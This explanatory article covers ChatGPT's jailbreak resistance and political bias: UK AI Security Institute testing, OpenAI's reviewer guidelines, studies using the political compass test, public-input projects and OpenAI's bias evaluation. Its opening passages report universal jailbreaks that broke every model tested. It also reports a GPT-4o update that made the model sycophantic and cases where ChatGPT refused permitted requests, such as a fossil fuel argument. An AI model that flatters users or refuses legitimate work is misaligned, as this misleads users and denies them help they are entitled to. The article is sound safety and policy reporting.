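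Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. This is a harder test of a model than measuring how often it refuses. Computer Weekly reported that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. For some models, it rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, but the testers had still broken every system they tried, according to the summary of a talk by the institute's Xander Davies in *State of Jailbreaks*.

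Davies also found that more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Scores on tests of general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. He concluded that resistance improved because of the effort companies put into defence, which suggests that OpenAI cannot rely on greater capability alone to prevent jailbreaks.

In 2026, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced prohibited material on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI says it strengthened the later GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 against attacks of this kind, so the newest models probably resist them better than this result suggests.

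These findings are compatible with OpenAI's high refusal rates, because the company mostly measures how many of a large number of attacks fail, while the institute measures how long skilled people need to find one that works. OpenAI's figures are more relevant for an ordinary user who tries a few prompts, and the institute's for a determined criminal. Even several hours may overestimate the time such a criminal needs, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems and could replace much of the expert labour.

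Once someone has spent those hours finding a universal jailbreak, anyone who gets hold of it can use it at once, until the company notices and fixes the flaw. OpenAI therefore has good reason to want jailbreaks reported quickly, and it now runs a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting ways around its safeguards. The institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said that such schemes could help, as reporting flaws does for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

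## Political bias and who sets ChatGPT's rules

OpenAI denied intending any political slant after ChatGPT was accused of being "woke". It wrote in a post on 16 February 2023 that it had instructed reviewers in its guidelines not to favour any political group, and that biases which emerged anyway were "bugs, not features".

### What OpenAI told its reviewers

OpenAI released only the part of the guidelines that dealt with political and controversial topics. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’*, an article for Fortune, that the company had written the guidelines in July 2022 and updated them in December, after ChatGPT's launch. They covered "culture war" topics such as abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. ChatGPT was supposed to offer to describe the views of different people and movements on these topics, without siding with a party or judging a group as good or bad.

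If a user asked for an argument in favour of something, ChatGPT was generally supposed to write it. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* quotes OpenAI's example, an argument for using more fossil fuels, which the chatbot should provide "without qualifiers". For anything that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery, the chatbot could describe arguments people had made in the past but not argue for it in its own voice.

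One complaint The Verge listed was that ChatGPT had refused to write an argument for using more fossil fuels. Under the guidelines this was a mistake, so OpenAI's word "bug" seems fair here. But OpenAI may have added the fossil fuel example to the guidelines in December because of such complaints, and the reviewers may have had no clear rule before then.

In a similar case, ChatGPT wrote a poem about Joe Biden but declined to write one praising Donald Trump. It said it wasn't programmed to produce "partisan, biased or political" content, according to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*. OpenAI's guidelines did rule out content that tries to influence the political process. Reviewers might have rejected both poems under a strict reading of that rule or accepted both under a relaxed one, but neither reading explains why ChatGPT wrote only the one about Biden.

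The guidelines are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but they don't show what the model learned. A slant could also come from the internet text used in pre-training, the reviewers' own opinions, or the way the model generalised from their examples.

The post made three broad promises. OpenAI would improve ChatGPT's defaults by reducing "both glaring and subtle biases" and mistaken refusals. It would let users customise ChatGPT within "limits defined by society". It would also give the public influence over both the defaults and the hard bounds, the limits that no user can change. The company said that deciding all this alone would break a commitment in its charter to avoid concentrating power.

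### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Agarwal admitted to Heikkilä that the labellers did not represent the wider world. Ouyang and colleagues, Agarwal among them, had acknowledged this a year earlier, writing that InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI had picked them with a test that measured how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the company's researchers. Selecting for agreement probably narrowed the range of opinion, because it favoured people who judged answers as OpenAI's staff did.

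Even so, two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers, whom it had not screened and who produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did, so InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of 40 people. But the new group came from the same two suppliers, and most of the prompts asked for things like stories or ideas, where political differences probably matter less than in a question about abortion.

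The researchers also tested for bias with two sets of paired sentences. Winogender covers gender stereotypes about occupations, and CrowS-Pairs covers a wider range of stereotypes. If a model gives one sentence in a pair a relative probability of p, the score is the entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model with no preference has p = 0.5 and scores 1, the maximum. A model that strongly prefers one sentence, with p = 0.9, scores about 0.47. InstructGPT did about as badly as GPT-3, and its scores got worse when the researchers told it to be respectful.

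This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it sounds, because the score drops when a model becomes more certain, whether it favors the stereotype or its opposite. The researchers thought InstructGPT had simply become more certain. Neither test covers party politics, so the results can't settle the conservatives' complaint, but they do show that RLHF did not measurably reduce the biases tested.

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues listed other people who had shaped the model. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. For much of the project, the prompts came from customers OpenAI had chosen from a waiting list that started with its own employees. The researchers concluded that nobody could train a system to match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested building models that different groups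 could adapt to their own values.

The goal of building models that represent different worldviews, which Agarwal described to Heikkilä in 2023, was therefore at least a year old, as were the objections to it. The researchers had pointed out that a model adapted to one group could still affect everybody else, and that somebody would have to decide which groups to represent.

### Heikkilä's August 2023 stories

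Heikkilä returned to the subject on 7 August 2023 in *AI language models are rife with different political biases*, this time reporting on a study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested 14 language models on the 62 statements of the political compass test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Both scales run from −10 to 10. Models that generate text wrote a response to each statement, and a separate program judged whether the response agreed with it. Heikkilä reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most left-wing libertarian of the 14.

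The researchers then tested whether training text could cause such leanings. They could not retrain ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps its parameters private, so they used two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They trained these further on news articles and Reddit posts from the left, the centre and the right. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03. But most shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

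The models' political leanings also affected practical tasks. Versions of RoBERTa with left-leaning training were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, while those with right-leaning training tended to be better at detecting it against men and white people. The differences were modest. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. The models were also less likely to detect misinformation from media that shared their leaning.

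Chan Park, one of the researchers, disagreed with OpenAI's claim that biases were bugs and told Heikkilä that no language model could be entirely free of political bias. The next day, in *Why it's impossible to build an unbiased AI language model*, Heikkilä also wrote that an unbiased chatbot was technically impossible.

Park and OpenAI were partly addressing different questions, since a bias can be both unintended and impossible to remove. The retraining experiment partly supports Park, because ordinary news and discussion, with the hateful posts filtered out, was enough to shift a model. It does not show where ChatGPT's own leaning came from. Feng and colleagues thought RLHF might explain part of the difference between OpenAI's newer and older models. Consistent with that, another study found that models refined with human feedback tended towards the views of liberal, better-educated and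 wealthier people, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*. If fine-tuning added much of the slant, OpenAI could remove much of it by changing the guidelines or the reviewers.

The better argument for Heikkilä's "impossible" is that people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. Some readers would consider an argument for fossil fuels without caveats fair, while others would consider it misleading, and retraining ChatGPT won't change that.

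### How far to trust the political compass

Feng and colleagues acknowledged that the political compass test focuses on Western debates, and that critics fault it for vague statements, unclear scoring and a libertarian bias. Asking a chatbot to agree or disagree with statements can also produce contradictory answers. In an example from Brookings' *The politics of AI*, ChatGPT answered "Not support" both to the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the statement that it would be bad policy.

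*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough criticism of the test. Of 12 earlier studies that had used the test on language models, ten tried to make the models choose one of its four answers, none of which is neutral. When Röttger's team left out the instruction to choose, three of the four OpenAI models they tested never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave one valid answer out of 62. The team also examined a sample of invalid answers from all ten models in the study. In 95% of them, the model emphasised that it could not hold opinions, and in 63% it gave arguments for both sides.

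Small changes in wording also changed the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one. When they asked it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. That gap is bigger than the one between Biden and Trump on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, depending on the phrasing.

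Yet GPT-3.5 stayed on the libertarian left however the question was worded. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing earlier research in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires. The finding that ChatGPT leaned left when pressed for an opinion is therefore fairly solid, but its exact position and its rank among 14 models are much less certain. Feng's team avoided the worst of the problem by letting models answer in their own words, but their program still had to classify each answer as agreement or disagreement.

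A left-leaning score on a questionnaire also says little about what most users see, because people rarely ask a chatbot to fill one in.

### Public input

In May 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to continue the work. In May 2024 it published the first Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and invited comments until 22 May. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* pointed out that OpenAI did not explain whether or how it would use the comments. By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

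OpenAI published the main result in August 2025 in *Collective alignment* (2025), to which Agarwal was a core contributor. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and compared the two sets of rankings.

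People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec, which leaves a lot open, and OpenAI admitted that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model's reading. The average also obscures the most important result here, that the public and the Spec diverged on politics, the subject that started the argument in 2023.

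OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. It did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they had meant. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

This goes further than Ahmad's statement to Heikkilä that OpenAI was considering surveys or citizens' assemblies. But OpenAI had written in 2023 that many decisions about defaults and hard bounds "should be made collectively". In this survey, it consulted participants but chose the prompts, reviewed the results internally and kept the final decision. It had some reason to keep control, because the participants judged single answers and had no cause to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would let someone run a mass campaign of political manipulation. A citizens' assembly could have discussed such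 trade-offs.

### The consensus project

Agarwal told Heikkilä about a "consensus project" to measure how much people agree about the model's answers. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results under that name. The closest published work is *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which Agarwal co-wrote. It is unclear whether it grew out of the same project.

CoVal is a dataset built from the survey of 1,000 people. Participants ranked answers and rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and they could add their own criteria. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

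One prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, which is close to Agarwal's example of "are taxes good". On average, participants rated presenting arguments on both sides positively and taking "a clear, one-sided stance" negatively. People can disagree about a policy and still agree on how a chatbot should discuss it. But some criteria conflicted. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants gave positive ratings both to leaving out religious commentary and to explaining the relevant Islamic context. The researchers therefore made a shorter version of the dataset with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. It keeps the criterion about presenting both sides on basic income but leaves out both conflicting criteria on polygyny. The researchers warned that this version often reflects the dominant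 views among the participants.

Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the criteria could predict which answers people would prefer. Given two new answers, individuals preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A company can thus use such data to find an answer that suits people on average, but a large minority will still prefer a different one.

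### Customisation and its limits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed the most ambitious form of customisation. In early 2023 he imagined users writing a few pages about their values and getting an AI that acted accordingly, "because it should be your AI", The Verge reported. In July 2023 OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT, which let users tell it about themselves and how they want it to respond. In 2025 it added more settings for tone and style. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI stresses that these controls "don't change the facts", only how ChatGPT communicates them.

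Agarwal hoped for models that give people answers to match their politics, but ChatGPT is now supposed to be the same objective chatbot for everybody by default. The Model Spec still generally allows users to ask for an argument from any point on the political spectrum. The February 2025 edition also let ChatGPT discuss more controversial subjects in the name of "intellectual freedom", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*.

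Heikkilä had asked where OpenAI would draw the line on extreme ideologies. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its edition of 27 October 2025, gives part of the answer. It begins with "red-line principles", under which nobody may use OpenAI's models to facilitate severe harms such as crimes against humanity. A "chain of command" determines which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI conceded that its models did not yet fully follow the document. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it revises the text in response to experience and public feedback.

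OpenAI's 2023 warning about "sycophantic AIs" came true in April 2025, though not because of customisation. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, made it so flattering and agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. Heikkilä had mistakenly credited users' feedback with making ChatGPT more reliable in 2023.

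OpenAI warns on one of its help pages that ChatGPT may reinforce a user's strong opinion on a political issue by agreeing with it.

### OpenAI's own measure of political bias

In October 2025 OpenAI published a test for this and other kinds of slant in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that range from angry left-wing through neutral to angry right-wing. On immigration, for example, one question refers to "racist border militarization" and another is about why the military isn't being used against an invasion.

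A grading model gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It penalises five kinds of behaviour:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several legitimate ones
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The second of these shows how much OpenAI's position had changed since Agarwal spoke to Heikkilä. OpenAI now considers a chatbot biased if it reinforces its user's political views.

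GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is an improvement of perhaps 0.03 or 0.04. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on angry ones. Angry left-wing questions drew more biased answers than angry right-wing ones. The models seldom dismissed users' views, so they were probably agreeing more readily with the left-wing users. OpenAI's own test therefore gives some support to the conservatives' complaint.

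OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any sign of political bias. Most people ask about recipes, homework or code, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations. If one response in 200 were political, up to 2% of the political ones could be biased. A rate of 0.01% would also mean 100,000 biased responses in every billion.

GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so it may have given higher scores to answers like its own. OpenAI intended to use the test to train models as well as check them, so later scores could improve without the models becoming much fairer on other questions. The test covered American English and excluded answers that use web search.

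Edwards (2025) objected in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that the details of the test did not match OpenAI's talk of objectivity. The five criteria mostly concern tone and balance, and none measures whether an answer is true, so a calm, even-handed answer full of errors could score well. OpenAI limits the demand for balance to questions with several "legitimate" viewpoints, but somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. The Verge had raised that problem in 2023, when it asked whether ChatGPT should present the discredited view that climate change is just part of a natural cycle.

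Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, tests models for political bias by giving them pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political positions and comparing the responses. This does systematically what users did with the Trump and Biden poems, and it avoids relying on people who post only the most damning examples. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results.

Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors instead asked ordinary people. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics, as Harrison (2025) described in an article for Stanford's business school. Because Democrats saw it too, the complaint was not just conservatives disliking answers they disagreed with. Many of the models could give more neutral answers when prompted to, and more users trusted those answers. The article appeared in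 May 2025, about three months before GPT-5, so the study cannot show whether users would notice OpenAI's 30% improvement.
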